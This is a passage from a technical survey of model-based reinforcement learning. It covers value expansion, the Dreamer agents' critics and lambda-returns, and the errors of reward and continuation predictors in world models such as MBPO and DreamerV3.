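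All three papers use Soft Actor-Critic and the same five tasks in Brax, one of these simulators: InvertedPendulum, Cartpole Swingup, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In the 2022 paper, Palenicek and colleagues tried rollouts of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps with five seeds each. When the simulator generated the rollouts, most tasks improved notably up to 5 or 10 steps, and the gains flattened at 20 and 30. Walker2d and HalfCheetah got slightly worse at 30 steps. When a learned model generated them, long rollouts severely hurt performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the agent could not solve HalfCheetah with 30 steps. Palenicek and colleagues concluded that more accurate models would make value expansion more efficient, up to a point.

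Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the learned model a year later. In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used nine seeds, the learned model did almost as well as the simulator at the same rollout length. With either one, performance generally peaked at about 5 steps. The 2022 learned model also predicted the reward, while the model described in the extended version of the 2023 paper predicts only the change in state. It is unclear whether this difference explains why the damage disappeared.

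*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), the extended version, combines the results across tasks. With the simulator in the critic's target, the agent's best returns were up to about 20% higher than those of plain Soft Actor-Critic. With the learned model, they were not significantly higher. Model error therefore removed most of the gain, but eliminating that error could add no more than about 20%. Palenicek and colleagues also tested DQN, a Q-learning agent, on four small Atari-like games, using rollouts of up to 10 steps. Even the simulator brought no benefit there, and long rollouts sometimes hurt performance.

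A further comparison was with Retrace, an existing method that uses no model. Retrace builds multi-step targets from sequences of real rewards in the replay buffer, and gives later rewards less weight when the current policy is less likely to choose the stored actions than the policy that collected them. It learned about as efficiently as value expansion with a learned model and needed much less computation. On Hopper and Walker2d, training with five-step targets took 23 minutes with Retrace and five and a half hours with the simulator.

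Palenicek and colleagues then looked for what was limiting the gains. Longer rollouts made the targets much noisier because Soft Actor-Critic samples its actions randomly. But the gains also flattened with DDPG, which has no such randomness, and with Soft Actor-Critic when they averaged each target over 30 rollouts. The critic's gradients looked normal at all rollout lengths, and changing the discount factor on InvertedPendulum made no difference.

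The study's most informative measurement compared the average target at different rollout lengths, using 10,000 state-action pairs at each of 25 points during a Soft Actor-Critic run. The averages were nearly the same because the critic already predicted the average return well, which left little error for the imagined rewards to correct. This fits the arithmetic of the H-step target, where the discount shrinks the critic's error and so has little effect when that error is already small.

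In these tasks, long rollouts stop helping even without compounding model error, so that error cannot explain why they stop helping. It can still explain why a particular rollout fails, as on HalfCheetah in 2022, and Palenicek and colleagues note that poor models do harm learning. They left out Dyna-style methods because they considered it obvious that these benefit from a perfect model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil later tested MBPO, a Dyna-style method, with a perfect model, and their results make that benefit less obvious.

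### Rollouts of a hundred steps

An offline agent can't correct its critic with new experience, so the critic may contain much more error for a long rollout to remove. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that short targets are especially harmful in long tasks because each bootstrap passes on some bias. A reward 1,000 steps away takes 1,000 one-step updates to reach the first state, but only 10 updates with 100-step targets.

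Their method, MAC, makes such targets practical with a model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once. If each sequence has ten actions, a 100-step rollout needs 10 predictions instead of 100, so errors have fewer chances to compound. MAC also learns to predict the discounted sum of rewards over each sequence. To avoid actions unlike those in the dataset, MAC trains another network to imitate the dataset's behaviour. This network proposes several sequences, and the agent takes the one its critic rates highest. With rollouts of over 100 steps, MAC achieved the best results among offline model-based algorithms in Park and colleagues' tests, especially on long tasks.

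*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) extended the method to agents that see only images. In two sets of robotic puzzle tasks, it succeeded in 95% and 46% of attempts, while the best competing methods reached 22% and 20%. Two earlier model-based methods, which imagine only five steps, scored between 0 and 4% across all the robotic tasks in that benchmark. On two control tasks from another benchmark, however, MAC-v2 scored 31 out of 100, while a model-free method scored 53. Park and Levine report that long rollouts are critical to MAC-v2's performance. Comparison with the other methods can't establish this by itself, because those methods also differ from MAC-v2 in their models and in how they choose actions.

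These results limit how far the findings from Brax apply, but they come from a different kind of target. MVE and STEVE start from a real transition and keep its real reward. MAC and MAC-v2 train the state-value function entirely on imagined rollouts, so real rewards affect it only through the reward predictor's training. Longer rollouts don't correct a bias in that predictor. If it overestimates every reward by 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the learned values end up 10 too high at any rollout length, because the value at the end of each rollout contains the same error.

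## Dreamer: a critic trained in latent imagination

The best-known agents that train their critics on imagined rollouts belong to the Dreamer family. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced the first, Dreamer, in *Dream to Control*. DreamerV2 (2020), DreamerV3 (2023) and Dreamer 4 (2025) followed. In their imagined rollouts, the reward predictor generates every reward, and the states are vectors that the world model has learned to compute from images.

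### The latent state

The first Dreamer receives images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each contains 12,288 numbers, many of them irrelevant to the reward, and a single image can't show how fast a robot's leg is moving. The world model therefore condenses what the agent has observed and done so far into a latent state $s_t$.

This state has two parts. The first, $h_t$, serves as memory, and a recurrent network computes it from the previous latent state and action. The second, $z_t$, represents what is new at time $t$. When a real image is available, an encoder produces $z_t$ from $h_t$ and the image. In imagination there is no image, so a dynamics predictor produces $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Training pushes the outputs of the encoder and the dynamics predictor towards each other, which lets the model continue a sequence from its own predictions. During training, a decoder also reconstructs each image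 from the latent state, so that the state keeps the image's information.

Imagining latent states takes much less memory and computation than imagining images. DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) presented in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, trains on batches of 50 sequences with 50 steps each. Because the model doesn't have to generate images, a single GPU can run 2,500 imagined rollouts at once, one for each step in the batch. Hafner and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that predicting compact states accumulates less error than predicting images.

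Latent states also suit a value function. The Bellman equation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, which a single image usually doesn't. In imagination, the latent state meets this condition because the model computes each state only from the previous state and action. DreamerV2's critic can therefore take the latent state as its only input, and it has just 1 million parameters, compared with 20 million in the world model. But the critic estimates returns in the latent world, which can differ from real returns. If the encoder leaves out a small object that determines the reward, two situations with different real returns can share one latent state, and the critic must give both the same value.

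### One training cycle

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe DreamerV3, and *Nature* published their work on it in 2025. The agent repeats these steps:

1. The actor chooses actions in the environment, without searching ahead, and the agent stores the results in its replay buffer.
2. The agent draws 16 stored sequences of 64 steps, encodes them into latent states and updates the world model on them.
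3. Starting from these encoded states, the world model runs forward for 15 steps. At each step, the current actor samples an action and the model produces the next latent state.
4. The reward and continuation predictors add their outputs for each imagined step.
5. The agent works backwards through each rollout and computes a lambda-return for every state in it.
6. It fits the critic to these returns and uses them to update the actor.

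A 15-step rollout covers very little of most tasks. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 takes 20 actions per second, so a rollout lasts three quarters of a second. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond, so the critic has to estimate the rewards from nearly all of that time.

### Computing the lambda-return

For a rollout of $H$ steps, the lambda-return is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left[ (1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1} \right], \qquad R_H = v(s_H).$$

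Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ the predicted probability of continuing and $v$ the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step target. At $\lambda = 1$ it adds up all the imagined rewards and bootstraps only at the end. (The DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 papers print $v_t$ where this formula has $v(s_{t+1})$, but the DreamerV2 paper and later descriptions of DreamerV3's critic use the next state.)

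Suppose a rollout has three steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the critic's values at the three later states are 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0, and every $c$ is 1. The calculation starts at the end, where $R_3 = 2.0$.

| Step $t$ | Reward | Value of next state | Calculation | $R_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 2.0) | 2.8 |
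| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 2.8) | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.53) | 0.9135 |

Of the 0.9135 return at the first state, 0.3645 (about 40%) comes from the final critic value, 0.3465 from the critic's values at the two states in between, and only 0.2025 from the imagined reward. At the last step, the final value supplies 1.8 of the 2.8. If the final state is really worth 1 instead of 2, the three returns, from last to first, should have been 1.9, 1.125 and about 0.73.

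The continuation predictor can change the result just as much. If it outputs 0 at the last step, meaning that the episode ends there, the final value no longer contributes, and the returns from last to first become 1, 0.72 and 0.549.

DreamerV3 uses $\lambda = 0.95$, $\gamma = 0.997$ and $H = 15$. With these settings, the final critic value has a weight of about 0.47 in the first state's return, and the 14 critic values before it have a combined weight of about 0.50. If the critic is too high by 10 at every state, this target is too high by about 9.7, compared with 9.97 for a one-step target. At these rates, the error would take about 22 rounds of training to halve with the 15-step return and 231 with the one-step target, if each round fitted the critic exactly to its targets.

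In a task that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, the correct value is 333. Once the critic has learned this value, the imagined rewards supply only about 10.5 of each first-state target, and the critic supplies the rest. The imagined rewards still determine what the critic converges to, but only gradually.

### How the critic changed up to DreamerV3

All four versions train the critic towards lambda-returns. They differ in how the critic represents a value, how they keep its targets stable, and how the actor uses the result.

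| | Dreamer | DreamerV2 | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's output | One number | One number | Probabilities over a range of values | Probabilities over a range of values |
| Loss | Squared error | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Slow copy of the critic | None | Computes the targets | Regularises the critic | None described |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
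| Scaling for the actor | None | None | Divides by the range of returns | Uses only the sign of the advantage |
| Data | Grows during training | Grows during training | Grows during training | Fixed dataset |

The first Dreamer trains its actor by backpropagating the gradient of the lambda-returns through the critic, the predicted rewards and the model's transitions to the actions. Because the gradient reaches the actions through the model, Dreamer doesn't need an action-value function. Hafner and colleagues found no need for a slowly updated copy of the critic.

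"Dream to Control" tests what the critic contributes by training an actor only on the imagined rewards inside the rollout. This agent did well on tasks that mostly require quick reactions, such as walking, but not on tasks where actions are rewarded later, such as those with the one-legged hopper. The paper also compares Dreamer with PlaNet, an earlier agent that has no critic and uses the same kind of world model to plan each action. With rollouts of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and tied on the other four. It was also less sensitive to the length of the rollout. These comparisons are the most direct evidence in the Dreamer papers that the critic matters, though an agent can benefit from a critic whose values are inaccurate.

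In the main comparison on these tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps, while PlaNet averaged 332. D4PG, a strong model-free agent whose scores came from an earlier publication, averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

DreamerV2 computes its targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic, as Soft Actor-Critic does, and refreshes the copy every 100 updates. In Atari games, it also uses the critic's value as a baseline for training the actor, which makes an action more likely if the advantage, $R_t - v(s_t)$, is positive and less likely if it is negative. The return $R_t$ also includes the critic's estimates, so some of the critic's errors cancel. With DreamerV3's settings, a critic that is too high by 10 everywhere raises the first return by 9.7 and the baseline by 10, so the advantage falls by only about 0.3. If the critic is too high only at states late in the rollout,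 these errors don't cancel, and the actor learns to prefer actions that lead to those states.

Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on the 55-game Atari benchmark by learning its behaviour purely inside a separately trained world model. Using 200 million frames, it beat Rainbow and IQN, the leading single-GPU model-free agents. The result supports the method as a whole, including a new kind of latent state made of discrete variables, but is only weak evidence about the critic on its own.

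DreamerV3 was instead designed to use the same settings for every task. Returns can differ between tasks by several orders of magnitude, so a squared error can produce gradients of very different sizes. To avoid this, DreamerV3's critic outputs a probability for each of a series of bins. The gaps between bins grow exponentially with distance from zero, and the value is the average of the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities. To train the critic, the agent divides the probability between the two bins nearest the target. If these lie at 1.72 and 6.39, a target of 2.8 becomes a probability of 0.77 for the lower bin and 0.23 for the upper one. The loss compares only probabilities, so its gradient doesn't grow with the size of the return.

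Hafner and colleagues also chose this output because returns can cluster around several separate values. If a state leads to a return of either 0 or 100, the critic can represent both possibilities. But the lambda-return uses only the critic's average, so the bootstrapped part of a target omits the spread of outcomes after the rollout.

DreamerV3 keeps a slow copy of the critic, whose weights are a moving average of the critic's own, but no longer computes targets with it. An extra loss term instead pulls the critic's output towards the copy's, which lets the agent compute returns with the current critic. The output weights of the critic and the reward predictor start at zero, because random weights can produce large imagined rewards and values early in training, which delays learning. The critic also learns from replayed sequences with their real rewards, at a lower loss weight.

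Return scaling affects the actor, not the critic's targets. DreamerV3 tracks the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns and divides the advantage by it. If that distance is 500, an advantage of 50 becomes 0.1. If the distance is below 1, the agent leaves the advantage unchanged to avoid amplifying noise in tasks where rewards are rare. This allows one fixed setting for how much the actor explores.

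In ablations on 14 tasks, each of these robustness techniques improved average performance, though each mattered only on some tasks. The loss that trains the latent dynamics had the largest effect, followed by return scaling and then the bins. The bins test covered both the reward predictor and the critic, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the critic's distribution. Hafner and colleagues also tested stopping either the image reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so the critic relies on a representation that the model learns largely independently of value.

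DreamerV3 outperformed a wide range of specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. These included 18 Control Suite tasks without image inputs, where MBPO had often failed. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. It found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, although by the end it obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes.

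With $\gamma = 0.997$, the weight of a future reward halves every 231 steps, or about 12 seconds of play, so the critic can't have learned this by predicting the diamond's reward from the start of an episode. The environment gave a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and the agent could learn to reach them one after another.

### Dreamer 4: a critic without new experience

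Unlike earlier Dreamers, which learn online, Dreamer 4 learns offline. It trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, without interacting with the game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*).

Training has three phases. First, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters learns to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Second, the agent learns to imitate the players and predict rewards on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a pickaxe. The rewards come from game events recorded in the dataset, and each is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Third, the agent adds a critic and trains it together with the actor on imagined rollouts that start from recorded play. The transformer, which serves as the world model, stays frozen during this phase.

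The critic keeps DreamerV3's lambda-returns and bins, but the actor uses it differently. PMPO, the method that trains the actor, uses only the sign of the advantage. An advantage of 0.1 counts as much as one of 50, so returns don't need rescaling across tasks. Critic errors that change the size of an advantage but not its sign also have no effect on the actor's update. When two actions have nearly equal returns, however, a small error can reverse the sign and make the update discourage an action it should encourage.

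The main safeguard against overestimated values is a penalty for moving away from the policy that imitates the players. Half of the world model's training sequences showed a player completing a task, because successes are rare in ordinary play. As a further safeguard, Hafner and colleagues left these sequences out of the loss that trains the video predictions in the second phase "to avoid optimistic generations". A model that learned mostly from successes could predict success too often, and the critic would then learn values that are too high.

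To measure the effect of imagination training, they compared the agent before and after the third phase, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each.

| Item obtained | Before imagination training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The gains are largest for items that require a long sequence of steps. The agent also made an iron pickaxe faster, in 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone, but it did so in only seven of the 1,000 episodes. The increase in iron pickaxe successes from 169 to 290 is firmer evidence that imagined rewards improved the policy. The comparison doesn't separate the critic's effect from those of the reward predictor and the actor's new objective,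 because all three first affect the policy in the third phase.

The rates at which Dreamer 4 and DreamerV3 obtain diamonds in Minecraft aren't comparable. DreamerV3 learned online, had episodes half as long, received its inventory as numbers and could craft items with a single command. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and acted only through the mouse and keyboard.

An updated edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes Dreamer 4's success to a more expressive model and a large, varied dataset, which make imagination accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in real data. But the survey notes that the model is slower to sample from. When people played inside the model, they completed 14 of 16 test tasks, but items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. These errors could affect rewards, because many of the 20 training tasks reward the agent for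 obtaining such items.

### The same critic with other world models

*Transformers are Sample Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) describes IRIS, an agent that trained a critic inside a transformer before Dreamer 4 did. IRIS converts each Atari frame into a short series of discrete tokens, and a transformer predicts the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the episode ends. The actor and critic learn from these rollouts with lambda-returns, much as in DreamerV2. Unlike the first three Dreamers, IRIS turns its predictions back into images for the actor and critic, which takes extra computation. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outperformed IRIS on the 26-game benchmark with two hours of play per game.

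Two agents from 2026 keep DreamerV3's critic but change the world model in another way, by removing the decoder. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) does so because image reconstruction can use much of the model's capacity on backgrounds and miss small objects that determine the reward. Its model instead learns latent states that match a compressed version of the current image. NE-Dreamer, the agent in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), learns to predict the compressed version of the next image.

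Both groups kept the lambda-return, the critic that outputs a distribution, and DreamerV3's return scaling. Bredis and colleagues also state that their rollouts last 15 steps and that all their settings match DreamerV3's. Morihira and colleagues also kept the critic's additional training on replayed sequences. These parts have become standard, and researchers leave them unchanged while they work on something else.

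With the critic unchanged, differences in performance mostly reflect the latent state it receives. R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on ordinary Control Suite tasks and trained 1.59 times faster. It did substantially better on versions with tiny important objects, such as a target at a third of its usual size. NE-Dreamer matched DreamerV3 in the Control Suite and clearly beat it on four navigation tasks that require memory, with five seeds and models of equal size. Almost all of this advantage disappeared when Bredis and colleagues made their model match the current image instead of the next one. The critic and its targets were the same in both cases, so the critic's usefulness depended heavily on what the latent state retained about the past.

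## Reward and continuation predictors as the source of imagined reward

The critic can only learn about rewards that appear in its imagined rollouts, however well the latent state summarises the past. In DreamerV3, the reward predictor supplies these rewards, and the continuation predictor determines how much the later ones count. The agent trains both predictors on real experience, then uses them on imagined states, for which the environment has provided no rewards or termination signals.

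### Real labels, imagined inputs

DreamerV3 trains the two predictors along with the rest of its world model. It compares their predictions on each stored step with what the environment returned, so further updates can correct errors on those steps. For rewards, Hafner and colleagues use the same kind of bins and cross-entropy loss as for the critic. For continuation, they use logistic regression, with a label of 1 if the episode continued and 0 if it ended.

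Imagined transitions have no ground-truth labels, so an error in the predicted reward enters the critic's target uncorrected, and the loss falls as the critic learns to reproduce it. Correcting the predictor usually requires real transitions similar to the imagined ones.

Hafner and colleagues train Dreamer 4's reward predictor on recorded play, without collecting new transitions. From each state, it predicts the rewards for the current step and the next eight. They then keep the predictor fixed while the critic trains on its outputs.

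Other agents depend less on these predictors. MuZero, for example, learned chess, shogi and Go by searching through a learned model. According to *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024), MuZero runs its model forward for several steps and trains it to match the reward and a value target at each step.

| Algorithm | Is the reward learned? | Is termination learned? | Does the critic see real rewards? |
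|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q | Yes | Only as part of the predicted next state | Yes, after every real step |
| Value expansion (MVE) | No, it uses the true reward function | No, it uses the true rule | Yes, as the first reward after a real state |
| STEVE | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the first reward in each target |
| MBPO | Yes, by the networks that predict the next state | Not among the model's outputs | In about 5% of each batch, or not at all in the published pseudocode |
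| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an extra loss with a weight of 0.3 |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes, then fixed | Unclear: the return contains a continuation flag, but the method describes no predictor for it | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Not among its outputs | Yes, through its value targets |

Hafner and colleagues added DreamerV3's extra loss to improve value estimates in environments where rewards are hard to predict. MuDreamer, a variant of DreamerV3, has two value functions. One is part of the world model and learns from real rewards in replayed sequences, which helps shape the latent state. The other is the critic that trains the actor, and it still learns from imagined rewards.

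### Small errors in continuation

A continuation probability multiplies everything after it, so it can change a value even when every predicted reward is correct. In the three-step lambda-return example, setting the last continuation probability to 0 cut the first return from 0.9135 to 0.549.

In long tasks, a much smaller error is enough. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step and the predictor always outputs $c$, the critic converges to

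$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma c}.$$

If the predicted reward is 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.997$, the value is about 333 with a predicted continuation probability of $c = 1$, about 250 with $c = 0.999$, and about 77 with $c = 0.99$. With $c$ at 1, the reward predictor would have to output 0.23 instead of 1 at every step to lower the value to 77.

These errors barely change the predictor's training loss. When the correct label is 1, an output of 0.99 adds only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. Overestimating the chance of continuation inflates values. If every step has a 1% chance of ending the episode, the correct value is 77. A predictor that always outputs 1 is right on 99% of steps but produces a value of 333.

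### Why MBPO's predicted rewards fell to zero

A reward predictor can also fail on the data it was trained on. MBPO did no better than a random policy on seven Control Suite tasks, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil looked for the cause in one of them, humanoid-stand. They trained MBPO's model on data collected by Soft Actor-Critic and revealed gradually, so that the model had good data regardless of MBPO's own policy. Rewards in this suite lie between 0 and 1 per step. The real rewards in the data were well above zero, but the model's predictions clustered near zero. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil plot this for one seed and report the same pattern in several.

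They trace it to the scale of the training targets. Each network in MBPO's ensemble predicts the change in state and the reward as a single vector, and one loss covers the whole vector. MBPO rescales the networks' inputs to a common range but not their targets. Suppose a joint's velocity changes by about 10 per step and the reward is 0.8. With a squared-error loss, a 10% error in the predicted velocity change adds 1 to the loss, while predicting zero reward adds only 0.64. Training therefore does little to make the network learn the reward.

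The critic learns mostly from these predictions, because 95% of each batch is synthetic. If the real reward is 0.8 on every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the correct value is 80. If the model predicts a reward of 0 for the synthetic 95%, the critic settles at 4. This matches the near-zero values of some critics in Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's earlier experiments, while others fell to around −100,000,000. Adding normalisation layers to the critic reduced the extreme values, but MBPO still failed.

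To test the explanation, they rescaled the reward and each part of the next state separately, using running statistics from the replay buffer. The error in predicted rewards fell to nearly zero. In online training with three seeds, the critic's values now rose as the agent explored, and MBPO improved on humanoid-stand for the first time. This is good evidence that target scaling matters, but it doesn't show that the reward alone caused the failure, because the change also rescaled the state targets.

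MBPO still did worse than Soft Actor-Critic, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil identified a separate cause. MBPO predicts the difference between the next state and the current one, known as residual prediction. This often helps when states change slowly, but on humanoid-stand it led to high predicted variance, which made the synthetic next states unreliable. Predicting the next state directly lowered the variance.

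Across the seven tasks, rescaling alone fixed the predicted rewards but left returns low, and direct prediction alone left returns close to random. With both changes, MBPO kept its strong results in Gym and beat Soft Actor-Critic on all of the seven tasks except hopper-stand and hopper-hop. Removing the hopper's contact sensor, whose signal jumps abruptly, let MBPO with both changes match Soft Actor-Critic on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop.

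The same repair also worked for two methods derived from MBPO that filter, reject or penalise synthetic data when the model is uncertain. Both had failed on humanoid-stand without it.

### Rewards too rare to predict

DreamerV3 gives the reward its own predictor and loss term, but the predictor can still miss rewards that occur on only a few steps. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) compared its predictions with the true rewards in four environments. It missed most of the rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements. In RoboDesk, where a robot arm has to complete three tasks in order, the predictor didn't reliably detect completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after learning the first.

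Lee and colleagues attribute this to timing. In another of their tasks, the reward arrives when a rock first touches a dump truck, a moment that the camera images don't show clearly. If the reward of 1 comes at step 10 and the model predicts it at step 11, the squared error is 2, with 1 for the missed reward and 1 for the false one. Predicting no reward gives a squared error of only 1.

Uncertainty about when a reward arrives doesn't by itself explain why DreamerV3's reward predictor leaves rewards out. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to fall on step 10 or step 11, the best prediction under squared error is 0.5 on each. A well-trained predictor would therefore spread the reward over both steps but keep its total. Absolute error does favour dropping the reward when it could fall on any of three or more steps with equal probability, but DreamerV3's loss, like squared error, favours the average.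 Lee and colleagues found that training with absolute error made performance on RoboDesk significantly worse.

Part of the explanation is that sparse rewards are rare in the training data. The agent learned faster when Lee and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from those containing a sparse reward. Making the reward predictor larger had almost no effect.

Their method, DreamSmooth, helped more than either. It spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the episode enters the replay buffer. A reward of 1 might become 1/9 on each of nine steps, so a prediction that is off by one step produces only a small error. The agent trains only on the smoothed rewards, so its critic learns their value instead of the value of the original rewards. The effect on values is small, since moving a reward by four steps changes its discounted value by about 1.2% when $\gamma$ is 0.997.

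With three seeds per task, smoothing clearly improved DreamerV3 on RoboDesk, rotating a block in a robotic hand, and loading rocks. Smoothing also helped MBPO on the hand task, although MBPO first needed 100 episodes from a trained DreamerV3 agent to make any progress.

In Crafter, the predictor detected rewards more often for 15 of 19 achievements, yet the agent performed worse than unmodified DreamerV3 with two of the three smoothing methods. Both methods spread rewards backwards in time as well as forwards, so the predictor has to predict rewards before they happen. Lee and colleagues found that predictors trained this way predicted more rewards where there were none. The detection test doesn't measure these false positives because it only covers steps where a reward was due. Smoothing only forwards in time avoided most of the damage, and Lee and colleagues prove that it leaves the best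 policy unchanged if the state includes the agent's history.

Later work has tried to give rare rewards more weight in training. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports that early successes are so rare that the world model learns slowly from them. It groups episodes by total reward and weights each group's loss by the inverse square root of the group's frequency. With 900 failures and 100 successes in the buffer, each success would count three times as much as a failure, raising the successes' share of the total weight from 10% to 25%. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) instead replays some sequences more often, based partly on their return and on the error in their value estimates. It also rewards the agent for reaching states where several world models predict different rewards. The paper reports faster learning, particularly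 when rewards are sparse.

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) argues that DreamerV3 struggles with sparse rewards because it explores poorly, relying on randomness in its policy that isn't enough to find them. The paper adds a loss that steers the model's transitions towards higher rewards, so that the actor tries more promising behaviour. This improved results in several sparse-reward tasks, though it also deliberately makes imagined rewards too high. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent that has never received a reward can't learn to predict it. But poor exploration can't explain the errors that Lee and colleagues found, because the rewards their predictor missed had occurred in the episodes they examined.

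### Rewards for states that don't exist

Some world models generate images, which the agent can use to judge success. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video model, applies a success classifier to each generated frame and turns its output into a reward of 0 or 1. The classifier learns from labelled examples of success. Its usefulness depends on how it classifies generated frames that contain mistakes.

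*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows why real examples can't settle this. In its game Shooter, a ship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1, a hit gives 10, and a hit in the centre gives 20. The screen shows a different explosion for each kind of hit. The dynamics model predicts every pixel from a small patch around it. If the patch is too small to include the bullet, the model draws a garbled explosion that the real game never produces.

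No real transition contains this image, so it has no real reward. A reward function written by someone who knows the rules returns 0, because the image doesn't show a correct explosion. But the most useful reward for planning is 20, because the agent did hit the centre of the target. The right reward for a hallucinated state therefore depends on which mistakes this particular model makes.

To fix this, Talvitie runs the model and the environment in parallel from the same state with the same actions. After $t$ steps the environment is in state $s_t$ and the model is in state $z_t$, which may be wrong. Given $z_t$, the reward predictor learns to output the real reward from $s_t$. In the example, it learns to predict a reward of 20 for the garbled explosion.

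He supports this with a bound on the average error in the model's values over $T$ steps:

$$\epsilon_{\text{val}} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \left| R(s_t,a_t) - \hat{R}(z_t,a_t) \right| \,\right].$$

The bound has no separate term for errors in the predicted states, so a wrong state does not increase it if that state's predicted reward is right. Earlier bounds in effect added the maximum reward for every wrong state.

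The experiments compared three sources of reward over 50 trials: the hand-written rule, a predictor trained on real states, and a predictor trained on the dynamics model's states. The results differed most when the dynamics model used patches that were too small but had been trained to recover from its errors. Planning then failed with the hand-written rule, did poorly with the predictor trained on real states, and did about as well as with a perfect model when it used the predictor trained on the dynamics model's states. Planning failed in this setting when the dynamics model hadn't learned to recover from its errors, so a better reward predictor isn't always enough.

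Talvitie's planner averaged the returns of random rollouts and had no critic, but the same predicted rewards would enter a critic's targets. His proof is harder to carry over because it assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the rollout policy ignores the current state. An actor chooses actions based on the state, so once the imagined state differs from the real one, it may act differently in each, and the imagined rewards no longer correspond to the real ones.

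MuZero similarly trains its reward predictor on states that its model generates. DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor only on states encoded from real observations, and relies on the loss that trains its latent dynamics to keep imagined states close to the encoded ones.

### What the predictors retain when the task changes

An accurate predictor could also become inaccurate when the agent moves on to other tasks. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested this by training DreamerV3 on four small grid worlds in turn, without deleting anything from its replay buffer. The study has a single author and uses three seeds per experiment, but Nijjer committed to its protocols in advance. In all three runs, the agent became much worse at the SimpleCrossing task, with final returns of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25.

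The reward predictor had forgotten almost nothing. Nijjer measured the gap between its average output on steps where the agent succeeded and on steps without reward. At the end of training, this gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its size just after the agent learned SimpleCrossing. The predictor also gave no false rewards in episodes where the weakened policy failed. The continuation predictor still predicted real endings almost perfectly, and the critic's values for old states had risen slightly. These tests used states encoded from real images, so they don't measure either predictor's accuracy on imagined states.

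Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill without any new experience. DreamerV3's usual actor-critic training failed in all three runs. In one, the return reached 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38. In another, it dropped to zero, and the agent also lost most of its ability in a different task. Self-imitation succeeded in all three runs within 7,500 updates. The current actor generates imagined rollouts, the frozen predictors and critic score them, and the actor learns to copy the actions in the highest-scoring quarter.

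Nijjer attributes the failure to the reinforcement learning update because both methods used the same frozen model and starting states. But the actors generated their own rollouts, so the training data differed as soon as the actors did. Nijjer lists three untested explanations for how the update could cause the failure: the critic's overestimates enter the actor's targets through bootstrapping, noisy updates disrupt the rest of the policy, or the actor has lost some of its capacity to learn.

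### Scoring past an imagined ending

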